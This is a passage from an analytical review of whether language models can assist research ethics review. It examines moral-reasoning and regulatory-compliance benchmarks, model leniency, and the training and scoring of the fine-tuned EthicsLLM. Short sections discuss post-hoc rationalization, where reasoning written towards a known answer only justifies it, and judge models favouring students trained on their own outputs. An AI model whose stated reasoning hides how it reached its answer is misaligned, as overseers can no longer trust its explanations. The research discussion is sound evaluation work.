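They then gave seven models the experts' task of writing rubrics, using 100 cases and nearly the same instructions. GPT-oss-120b judged whether the point of each human criterion appeared anywhere in the model's rubric. The middle column shows the weighted share of human criteria that each model's rubric captured. The last column shows the score for an ordinary free answer to the same cases.

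| Model | Human criteria captured (%) | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three large models therefore left many considerations out of their free answers that they had the knowledge to include. Zhu and Lazar see nothing wrong with that, because writing a good analysis involves selecting and organising points.

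The models' rubrics also included considerations that the experts' rubrics lacked. Zhu and Lazar compared the rubrics of eleven models with the human ones on the 100 cases where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique points. The model rubrics had 5,748 unique considerations and the human rubrics had 2,542, or about five against two per comparison. One case concerns a journalist who may write about a favourite band after allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4's rubric included the point that a lifelong fan might be biased, and only the expert's included the point that the other band members might be blameless.

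The last part of the reply concerns the wording of the human criteria. The experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Together they changed 44% of the criteria. One original criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires an answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including those for treatment options and future care. With the new rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

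### Does the capture test separate strong models from weak ones?

Model size made little difference to how many of the human criteria a model captured. LLaMA 3.2 3B captured 81.2% of them with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while one of the models in the study has 397 billion. On average, the four small models captured only 3 points less than the three large ones, though their free answers scored 15 points lower. Two of the small models captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

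Small models may also have enough moral knowledge, as Zhu and Lazar infer, but an easy test would produce the same pattern. The instructions named the five dimensions and required at least 20 criteria, and the judge accepted a match if any item on the list made the same underlying point, even as a warning. Many human criteria are also general. The Himalayan rubric gives points for considering the implications of each option, weighing two competing values and stating a clear conclusion, and a list written for almost any dilemma would include all three.

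Zhu and Lazar report no control for how much of the capture score comes from such generic items. A simple one would compare each human rubric with a model rubric written for a different case. If the mismatched rubric still captured 60% of the criteria, a score of 81% would be much less impressive.

The ratio of 2.26 should be discounted similarly. Of the 5,748 considerations that only the models raised, 2,559 are what Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. These are sensible instructions for writing an answer, but Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers would not count them as moral considerations. Excluding this category for both models and humans lowers the ratio to about 1.6. Humans had slightly more unique considerations about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878), while the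 models had more about duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237).

The finding on generality is better supported, but 44% is a high estimate, since GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three model judges that Zhu and Lazar compared. On a sample of 100 cases, all three agreed that 23.8% of the human criteria broke the rule, compared with 5.8% of the criteria written by models. So the experts broke their own rule more often than the models did, though perhaps on a quarter of the criteria instead of nearly half.

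The rise of 18.4 points is harder to interpret. Some of the original criteria were unfair. In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, one criterion required the answer to "honestly" assess whether a small room was "suitable and humane", so an answer that discussed the dog's welfare could fail on the wording. But other rewrites removed the difficult part of the criterion. On the rewritten criteria, the scores of the five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely rose from 52–59 to 94–97. Almost any answer now passes these criteria, including those from Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose total score of 89.0 is within a point of GPT-5.4's.

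In ethics review, the valuable points are often specific. ChatGPT's generic review of the dementia study would have met a criterion that required it to "address consent", but not one about the participants' capacity to consent. Zhu and Lazar show convincingly that the original scores don't prove weak moral reasoning. However, their rewritten benchmark is too easy for high scores to prove strong reasoning.

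### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, seeing which moral considerations they raise, weighing these against each other, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the weighing. Writing a rubric draws on the first two but requires no decision, so it can't show whether a model would handle conflicts between moral considerations well.

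Committees that disagree about the gene variant might still list the same considerations: the family's need to prepare, the parents' role, the pupil's possible wish not to know and the risk to insurance. They would then disagree only about how much each one counts, which the list leaves out.

Zhu and Lazar base their claim about weighing on the higher scores after the rewrite. But a yes-or-no judge can easily credit an answer for weighing two considerations when it has only mentioned both and called for balance. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot test whether an argument is free of fallacies or whether its recommendation follows from the rest of the argument, and they claim only partial support for the fourth ability.

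Changing one fact in a case would better test whether a model weighs considerations. Suppose the variant in the sleep study caused a disease that doctors could prevent by starting treatment at 16. There would then be a much stronger reason to tell the pupil. A model that had weighed the considerations should now lean further towards disclosure, or explain why it doesn't, while one that only listed them would mention the benefit of a warning in both versions and might recommend the same consultation each time.

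### Acceptable answers and moral competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it also bases them on morally relevant considerations, according to a University of Alabama at Birmingham news article on co-author Joshua May (UAB Reporter, 2026).

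This difference matters in practice to a committee because a model's good answer to one dilemma can be weak evidence about the next. On standard test cases, the model may be repeating expert commentary from its training, as it may have done on the published cases in earlier tests. Its answers can also change with the format of the question or other details that should not matter. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that a model can't answer by guessing, and that systematically vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable for a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They add that moral norms vary between cultures and fields, a problem that no test can remove.

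An experiment by Chiu and colleagues gives some evidence that a model's reasoning affects its choice. In 30 cases, they replaced the model's own reasoning with an expert's argument for one of the two options. GPT-oss-120b changed its choice about 2% of the time when the argument supported the option it had already picked, and about 81% of the time when it supported the other one. A reviewer so easily persuaded would be a poor check on a persuasive applicant. The experiment probably exaggerates this danger, because the argument appeared as the model's own thoughts rather than as part of an application.

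Lazar gives the best answer to Haas and colleagues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. An ethics reviewer mostly needs analytical competence, because it assesses a study that other people will run. Lazar also looks for responses that are well reasoned and fall within a socially acceptable range, and he rejects the idea that every dilemma has a single right answer for models to match.

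On this view, tests can measure analytical competence piece by piece, by checking whether a model picks out the relevant features of a case, connects them with reasons and builds a sensible argument. If a model did all this across many new and altered cases, it would be hard to say what further evidence a committee needed. Haas and colleagues are right that acceptable answers to a fixed set of dilemmas don't establish competence, but acceptable answers to enough varied cases could come close to establishing the kind a reviewer needs.

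Lazar believes that models handle single written cases well and that the main challenge is now coherence, meaning that their judgements on different cases make sense together. His group built 100 series of seven statements in which some important feature increased step by step, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the feature grows. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, which had only learned to predict text, scored 10%. A committee would want more than 80%, since researchers can fairly expect it to treat a riskier version of a study at least as strictly as a safer one.

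### What the dilemmas leave out

The MoReBench cases average 195 words, and the longest has 393. Lazar, who defends the models' abilities, concedes that anyone who has summarised a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. A benchmark version of the sleep study would state that the team enrols every pupil who does not object. In the dossier, a reviewer might have to find that sentence on page 30 of the protocol, among details about room bookings and saliva tubes.

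The cases also end in a choice between two actions, whereas committees have the further option of requiring changes. Much of their skill lies in finding a change that removes the problem but still allows the research. A rubric can reward alternatives, but the question points the model towards one of two answers.

A bigger gap is that benchmarks rarely test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests for this, and for using prepackaged cases with the moral features already highlighted. In a benchmark, the model usually has to decide from the case description alone, whereas a committee can refuse to decide until the researcher supplies a missing consent form. Zhu and Lazar's data are somewhat hopeful, because the models' rubrics often told answers to separate facts from assumptions where the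 human rubrics did not. But a model can recommend this in general and still overlook that a particular consent form never mentions the future use of samples.

Finally, the experts had to keep the MoReBench rubrics as neutral between moral theories as possible, and the cases come with no regulations to apply. The criteria on harmless outcomes penalise illegal advice, but a committee also has to follow rules that limit its own reasoning. In an American review of the sleep study, a comment on school starting times would be a false alarm, even though a benchmark might reward it for thoroughness. The rule on assent would also still apply, however well a model argued that the pupils' silence was enough.

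## Can models tell whether a document complies with a regulation?

No large benchmark seems to test models on research ethics regulations. The closest test uses the European Union's AI Act. Under that law, companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must first assess whether the systems meet certain requirements. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) gave language models short documents like those a company might give its assessor, and compared the models' verdicts with those of legal experts. Like a research ethics committee, the assessor reads an applicant's own account and decides whether it satisfies the rules.

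### Fictional documents with planned breaches

Little real documentation of this kind is public, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts in three steps. The model first invented AI systems for eight uses, including exam proctoring, credit scoring and traffic safety. It then received one article of the Act and planned ways a system could break it. Each plan had to quote the provision, state the standard an expert would apply, describe the breach, and explain why it was realistic but subtle. Finally, the model wrote the documentation from the plan, with instructions to "show it, don't tell it". About two thirds of the excerpts came from a planned breach and the rest from a plan to comply. They cover five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

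One excerpt describes a traffic-monitoring system trained mostly on data from wealthy central districts. The outlying areas have about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The company reweighted its data, tried unsuccessfully to fill the gap with synthetic data, and added a warning to the manual.

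Few real applicants would describe a flaw so candidly. The instructions also excluded breaches that consisted only of missing details or false statements in the documentation. In ethics review, a missing detail can itself be a breach, as with the sleep study's consent form, which doesn't mention future use of the samples.

### What the experts made of them

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student labelled the excerpts, and their labels served as the answer key instead of the planned breaches. Three of the six read each excerpt, scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explained their scores. The instructions allowed about 20 minutes per excerpt.

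The three experts scored the traffic monitor 2, 3 and 3. All of them noticed the gap in the data, and none was satisfied with the company's response. But the expert who gave a 2 said the article has few clear-cut requirements, which made a 1 hard to justify. So although the breach was planned in advance and described in the text, none of the experts was confident that the system broke the law.

Across all the excerpts, the experts' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom tended to score about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both experts' scores in the analysis, which seems right, since an expert who reads a new law strictly isn't necessarily wrong.

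The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on credit scoring, under the article on risk management. One expert gave it a 1 and the other two gave it a 5. Their usual complaints under this article were that companies did not manage risks throughout the system's life, neglected vulnerable people, or left the monitoring to their customers. Readers who agree on the facts can still disagree on such points because they interpret the law differently. If a lender's software supplier reviews its risks once a year and relies on the bank to report problems in between, one lawyer could consider that a continuous process, while another could say that the supplier has handed its duty to the bank.

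When the experts did this work, no court had interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to fill in its details were unfinished. Amendments have since changed some of the Act's deadlines and prohibitions. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), a Brussels lawyer who advises companies on the Act calls it "a messy piece of legislation". A 1 beside two 5s might come from this legal uncertainty or from one careless reader, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

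### How closely the models matched

Ten models received the same excerpts as the experts, with the text of the relevant article and very similar instructions. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. Their main measure was a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors heavily, so that a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one. These are the results for seven of the models:

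| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as median (%) | Above median (%) | Below median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 40.8 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 |

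Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 113 of the 120 excerpts within one point of the median. It gave the traffic monitor a 3 for much the same reasons as the experts: the company had documented the problem thoroughly but had not solved it.

Kappa does not show whether a model's errors were too lenient or too strict. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o rated compliance above the experts on 42.5% of the excerpts and below them on only 5%, whereas Claude was more often too strict. An ethics office would therefore have good reason to prefer Claude for a first screen. The most lenient model, o3 mini, rated compliance above the experts' median on 54.2% of excerpts. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as a 5 where the experts gave a 4, but others may have passed a probable breach.

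Five of the ten models scored below the experts on average, so leniency is not universal. Leniency is also hard to remove by instruction. The standard prompt asked for "rigorous but fair" scores. When Marino and colleagues instead told GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair", its average bias fell from +0.458 points to +0.125. But its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error grew from 0.558 points to 0.642.

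The average error is the sum of the upward and downward errors, and the bias is the difference between them. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o erred upward by 0.51 points per excerpt and downward by 0.05. Under the harsh prompt, it erred upward by 0.38 and downward by 0.26. The harsh prompt reduced the upward error by only a quarter, and most of the improvement in bias came from added downward error.

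Raising the pass mark might work better. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o ranked the excerpts from least to most compliant almost as well as Gemini did (a rank correlation of 0.842 against 0.856), so its main fault was marking too high. The harsh prompt made the ranking worse, with a correlation of 0.791. An office could query anything such a model marks as a 4 and pass only a 5, but it would need some expert-labelled dossiers of its own to find the right threshold.

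### Matching the median and beating an expert

The experts' 0.651 measures how well individual experts agree with each other, while Gemini's 0.863 measures how well the model agrees with a median, which smooths out individual quirks. The two figures therefore don't show that Gemini outperforms the experts.

A newcomer can seem to agree better with a panel of experts than its members agree with each other, without being any more skilled. Suppose that every expert gives the correct score 70% of the time and otherwise misses by one point, equally often in either direction. Two such experts will give the same score 53.5% of the time. The median of three experts' scores is correct 88% of the time, because two of them must make the same mistake to shift it. A fourth expert of the same ability will match that median 63% of the time.

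Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with 60 excerpts and three experts. They left out one expert at a time and checked whether the model's scores or that expert's were closer to the other two experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified as an adequate substitute for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of them, and the other seven models for none. This is good evidence that Gemini could have replaced any one of the three experts without changing the labels much.

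The fairer test still rewards agreement with the majority. The excerpt with scores of 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5, the same as if all three experts had been certain of compliance. If the dissenter had spotted a real breach, a model that also spotted it and scored the excerpt 1 would be four points off, and the weighted kappa would penalise it 16 times as heavily as a one-point miss. A model can't show that it is better than the experts when their majority view defines the correct answer. In a real committee, the dissenter could explain the objection and might persuade the others.

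This problem can affect written criteria as well as medians. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) marked answers to 110 questions about the AI Act against criteria written by experts. One question asked whether a system that only removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The criterion required a clear "no", and a model judge gave a fail in 45 of 48 markings, typically because the answer was "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

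### Why leniency is the dangerous error

When a model is too strict about a study plan, a reviewer or researcher can read its objection and reject it. Any delays are visible, and someone will complain about them. A model that is too lenient raises no objection for anyone to check. A reviewer who trusts the screen will probably also spend less time on a document that passed, so the model's mistake weakens the human check that follows. The consequences then fall on participants, who have no part in the review.

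Models are also lenient with longer, real documents. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested 16 models on 150 published reports of clinical trials. CONSORT is a checklist of what such reports should contain, and experts had agreed on a verdict for each of 37 items per report. About 70% of the items were compliant, 15% were non-compliant, and the rest did not apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 80.6% of items, but a program that always answered "compliant" would be right on about 70%. On the non-compliant items, which the checklist is meant to catch, the best F1 of any model was 0.385.

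One recurring error was to treat a description of how the researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it. These are different safeguards, because a random list does not help if the doctor recruiting patients can look up who will get the drug next. A model could make a similar mistake in the sleep study by treating the parents' signed permission as evidence of the pupils' assent.

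The design probably exaggerated the leniency, though. He and colleagues had the models list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, and counted everything else as compliant, including any items the models had overlooked. An ethics office could avoid this by requiring a verdict and a quotation for every item, as in the British test on information sheets.

Tests with planted violations gave similar results. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check simulated customer-service conversations against company guidelines. In the healthcare conversations, GPT-5 correctly cleared 93% of the compliant replies and named the right guideline for them, but it flagged only 78% of the violations. GPT-4o's rates were 90% and 57%. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept violations that another model had missed, which lowers these detection rates.

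### Finding the rule and using it

Marino and colleagues' models had an easier job than an ethics reviewer in one important respect, because they received the one article that mattered. The traffic excerpt is also under 1,000 words, and no second document could contradict it. An equivalent test on the sleep study would ask for a score after supplying the rule on assent and the paragraph on enrolment, both of which a real reviewer has to find.

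*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the relevant rule itself. It uses 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator, and the model has to identify which articles of the privacy law each organisation violated. The answer key is the regulator's own rulings, which have more legal authority than the judgments of any panel of hired experts. With a plain prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-7B found 87.5% of the violations, but its F1 was only 29.4%. That implies a precision of about 18%, or more than four false positives for every correct finding. So a model that is free to choose among dozens of articles can also fail by reporting far too many violations.

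Some of the published errors by stronger models were too lenient. GPT-5 misjudged a case in which an employer's consent forms left out how long it would keep the data and the right to refuse. In another case, an agency gave facial images to contractors in June 2020 but did not disclose this until October 2021. A language model concluded that the disclosure made the agency compliant, although the law required the information to be available at any time. Both errors would be serious in a review of consent forms. The cases were also simpler than a dossier, because they were GPT-5's summaries of decisions in which the regulator had already picked out the relevant facts.

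Newer models are good at finding rules within a single well-known law. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval system met 95.4% of the criteria and cited 98.5% of the expected articles, or 90.5% when the subsection also had to be right. Only two of five specialist products did better overall. But the questions stated the facts, so the models didn't have to find them in a document. Research rules are also spread over more layers than one law. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) found that existing systems were already near their ceiling on American health privacy rules, which have a flat structure, but struggled with national research regulations that refer to one another across documents.

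A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model used the rule it was given. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the article, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (measured by kappa) fell from 0.775 to 0.654. Much of that agreement therefore did not depend on reading the law. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Four general-purpose open models were right about 90% of the time. Deleting the rule changed only 5–8% of their verdicts, replacing it with a rule from an unrelated field changed 8–12%, and reversing its obligations, so that "must" became "must not", changed 6–14%.

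The most likely explanation is that the cases were mostly easy. A company that leaks its customers' passwords has probably broken some rule, whatever the regulation's exact wording. The models were also fairly small and old. But the method would suit ethics review, because rules differ between countries and change over time. A tester could give a model the sleep study and change the definition of assent to include a pupil's silence. A model that applies the supplied rule should then accept the enrolment plan on that point, while one that relies on what it learned in training will still object.

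## What does training a model on ethics texts add?

Most of the models tested so far were general-purpose ones that had not been adapted for ethics review. For Mirror, however, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on questions and answers about research ethics. Both modes of Mirror use the resulting model, EthicsLLM. Its training material came from published texts, whereas Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, in *Chat-IRB?*, propose also including committees' own records.

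### Turning a library into questions

Ding and colleagues used search terms written by experts to find open-access documents. Software converted the documents to plain text and removed tables, reference lists and scanning errors. The resulting collection, EthicsCorpus, contains about 1.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
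| Books | 7,174 | 1,429 | 21,743 |
| Papers | 14,630 | 133 | 13,587 |
| Regulations and guidelines | 538 | 14.5 | 4,286 |
| Expert consensus statements | 82 | 0.53 | 1,602 |
| Total | 22,424 | 1,577 | 41,218 |

Doubao-1.6-seed, a general-purpose model from ByteDance, wrote several open-ended questions for each paragraph of the corpus. Many of the questions overlapped because ethics books repeat one another, so Ding and colleagues converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped questions with similar lists (at a cosine threshold of 0.75) and kept one from each group. Doubao then removed questions that were ambiguous, poorly supported by the text or dependent on outside context. The remaining 41,218 questions form a dataset called EthicsQA.

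EthicsLLM was trained on these questions, not on the 1.6-billion-token corpus itself, so the corpus size overstates its training data. On average, a book contributed only three questions, a regulation or guideline eight, and a consensus statement about twenty.

### Writing the reasoning

Each question comes with an answer and a chain of reasoning. To produce the reasoning, Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the base model, first worked through a sample of the questions in reasoning mode without seeing the answers. Human annotators kept the chains that were correct, well structured and in line with ethical principles. Doubao then used these as examples to write reasoning for every question. It was given the answers but told not to reveal them or obviously depend on them. An automatic filter rejected any chain that revealed the answer, and Doubao rewrote it until it passed.

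An invented training item, on the rule that the sleep study breaks, might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Parents have signed permission for their fifteen-year-old to join a study. May the researchers treat the pupil's silence as assent? |
| Reasoning | The participant is a minor, so the study needs the parents' permission and the pupil's own assent. Assent means affirmative agreement. A pupil who says nothing has not affirmed anything, and the parents' signatures cannot supply the pupil's agreement. |
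| Answer | No. The pupil has to agree actively. |

Ding and colleagues ran through the data three times and adjusted all of the model's parameters. Each batch mixed items that included the reasoning with items that went straight from question to answer, so that the model would learn to work in both ways. The training minimised this quantity, called the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

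Here N is the number of training items, xᵢ is the question in item i, and yᵢ is the text the model should produce, with or without the reasoning. P is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position t, given the question and the correct tokens before it. A correct token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that it gives 0.05 adds about 3.

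The model learns to reproduce the wording of its examples. The "No" in the invented item determines whether the answer is right, but the formula gives it the same weight as any other token, and the reasoning has many more tokens than the answer. The formula also does not measure whether the reasoning is valid.

### The scores

The test has 8,498 questions in two parts. The first part contains EthicsQA questions on general research ethics that Ding and colleagues held back from training. The second, EthicsQA-ER, covers the interpretation of regulations. The questions are multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended. The team also used two general tests to check whether the training had damaged other abilities: MMLU-Redux, which covers many academic subjects, and C-Eval, which tests knowledge and reasoning in Chinese. All figures are percentages.

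| Model | Reasoning mode | General ethics | Regulation | MMLU-Redux | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base model) | Off | 65.40 | 53.95 | 79.52 | 77.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 67.40 | 57.86 | 82.04 | 81.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 73.80 | 64.73 | 85.73 | 83.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | Off | 73.20 | 62.21 | 92.43 | 77.97 |
| EthicsLLM | Off | 76.07 | 66.06 | 79.13 | 77.08 |
| Qwen3-8B (base model) | On | 63.60 | 56.67 | 87.52 | 83.45 |
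| Qwen3-14B | On | 67.27 | 59.68 | 88.61 | 86.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 73.80 | 67.69 | 90.92 | 87.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 83.20 | 82.12 | 92.91 | 91.82 |
| EthicsLLM | On | 69.33 | 62.94 | 86.37 | 82.17 |

With reasoning mode off, fine-tuning added 10.7 points on general ethics and 12.1 on regulation. That put EthicsLLM slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 and of Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The general ethics part of the test probably has 1,500 questions, because every score on it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,500. If so, EthicsLLM got 43 more questions right than GPT-4.1 and 34 more than Qwen3-32B. Luck could explain much of those leads, but not the 160-question lead over the base model.

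Training on ethics texts slightly lowered EthicsLLM's scores on general tests, by less than a point on each test with reasoning mode off and a little over a point with it on.

Reasoning mode lowered EthicsLLM's score by 6.7 points on general ethics and 3.1 on regulation. EthicsLLM still beat its base model by about 6 points on each, but even its higher scores without reasoning were 7 points below DeepSeek-R1's on general ethics and 16 below on regulation. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its lead may owe more to the knowledge a model that large can store than to its reasoning. In the untuned Qwen models, reasoning mode added nothing on general ethics and only two or three points on regulation, compared with five to eight points on MMLU-Redux, so the ethics tests probably measure mostly recall.

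Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025), which announced the first version of Mirror, describes the 8-billion-parameter model as more accurate and professional in review than mainstream Chinese open models and advanced foreign closed ones. A Chinese open model easily beat it at answering questions, though that is a different task from review. The rivals all date from the first half of 2025, and EthicsLLM would very likely fall further behind the much stronger models their developers have released since.

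### Why reasoning mode made it worse

Ding and colleagues attribute the weak results in reasoning mode to a mismatch of style. Qwen3-8B already had its own way of reasoning, and the training pushed it towards Doubao's. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) provides some independent support for this explanation. It reports that training another small model on reasoning from an unsuitable teacher model clearly lowered its score on a programming test, and suggests that the teacher's reasoning may have differed too much from the student's in detail and complexity.

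The visible answers may also have done harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, the same base model, fine-tuned on solutions to 935 mathematics problems. For the first version, the model that wrote the solutions had not seen the answers, while for the second it was given each answer and asked to reason towards it. Every solution in both sets ended with the correct answer. On a standard mathematics test, the first version scored 95.1%, almost the same as the model before fine-tuning, and the second scored 78.9%. Solutions written towards a known answer tended to state it early and then justify it. The second version learned to do the same, which is of little use when the answer is unknown.

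Doubao's instruction to hide the answer may not have helped. When Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested similar instructions in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the answer had more influence on the choice of each next word. A filter that looks for leaked answers would miss this influence.

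How far this applies to EthicsLLM is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a model picks an answer instead of deriving one, and part of the ethics test is also multiple-choice. The damage might show up more in an actual review, where the model has to reason from a protocol to a conclusion without a list of options.

*ReEfBench* (2026), a study of reasoning in the Qwen3 family, suggests two more possible explanations. Models trained on a mixture of long reasoning and direct answers reasoned less well than models trained on reasoning alone, and EthicsLLM's training mixed the two in every batch. The study also found that models below 14 billion parameters tended to copy the form of a larger model's reasoning without its logic, and EthicsLLM has 8 billion parameters.

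Ding and colleagues didn't run an experiment to separate these causes. They could have had Qwen3-8B write its own reasoning without seeing the answers, then trained it only on the reasoning that reached the right answer. This would have removed both the foreign style and the visible answers. If reasoning mode still lowered the scores, the mixture of modes or the size of the model would be the more likely cause. They also didn't train a version on questions and answers alone, so it isn't clear that the reasoning, which took the most effort to produce, helped at all.

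### A test from the same source as the training

The test questions were held back from training, so EthicsLLM had not seen those exact questions. But they came from the same documents as the training questions, and the same model wrote and filtered both sets. For example, one paragraph on assent could have produced a training question about whether silence counts as assent and a test question about what assent requires. The grouping step would remove two versions of one question, but it might not remove two questions that depend on the same fact.

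EthicsLLM had also been trained on tens of thousands of examples of the kind of answer that scores well, including how much detail to give and whether to commit to a plain "no". GPT-4.1 had no such examples, which can matter a great deal. In the AI Act test, for instance, "not necessarily" failed against a criterion that required a clear "no". So part of the 10.7-point gain probably reflects familiarity with the test rather than a better grasp of ethics. The gain on regulation was just as large, which would be reassuring if those questions came from an independent source, but Ding and colleagues don't explain how they made them. An exam written by ethicists, from documents outside the corpus, would show whether the model's grasp of ethics had improved.

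A related problem is that Doubao marked the open answers as well as writing the questions and the reasoning. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested what happens when one model both supplies training data and judges the result. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts, trained small models on each set, and then had the three large models judge the small ones in pairs. In two of the three pairings, the judges clearly favoured the models trained on their own answers, but there was almost no effect between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

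The judges could not reliably recognise answers from models they had trained. However, for 82% of answers, a simple classifier correctly identified which large model had supplied the training data, so each teacher's influence was detectable in its student's writing. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or layout reduced the bias in the two pairings where it was strong.

The bias was largest in conditions that resemble Mirror's. It was stronger with fine-tuning than with other ways of using the large model's output, stronger in small models, and stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. However, Li and colleagues asked their judges to choose between two answers, which leaves more room for personal preference than marking a single answer does. Multiple-choice and true/false questions are not affected.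 Since Ding and colleagues report neither the share of open questions nor any check of Doubao's marks against human ones, the size of the effect is unknown. Having an unrelated model and a few ethicists re-mark a sample would be an easy way to estimate it.

### Does fine-tuning still pay in law and medicine?

Nobody else seems to have published a model trained for research ethics review, but developers have trained many for law and medicine. These models usually beat their own base models, as EthicsLLM did. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that medical training improved nearly every result. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

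EthicsLLM roughly matches a model four times its size, which is also typical. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), fine-tuned legal models with 7 to 14 billion parameters can match or exceed general-purpose models four to five times larger. The survey also warns that a model trained on machine-written reasoning inherits the biases of the model that wrote it and can't easily surpass that model. This warning applies to EthicsLLM too.

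The largest general-purpose reasoning models mostly outperform models specialized in law or medicine. In *LegalOne* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter legal model performed about as well as much larger general ones, but Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion parameters, came first. In a comparison by Warner and colleagues, the best medical model ranked eighth on questions with checkable answers, behind models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1. On open-ended tasks it ranked third, and a medical model with only 32 billion parameters narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) had models write the reasoning and rulings for 3,462 real Chinese court cases and found that legal models did not consistently outperform general-purpose ones.

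Base models have also improved, and a newer one can outperform a specialised model built on an older one. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compared medical models and found that specialised training raised the scores of two small models by 17% and 20% relative to their base models. But the best average score went to Qwen3-8B, the base model for EthicsLLM, which had no medical training.

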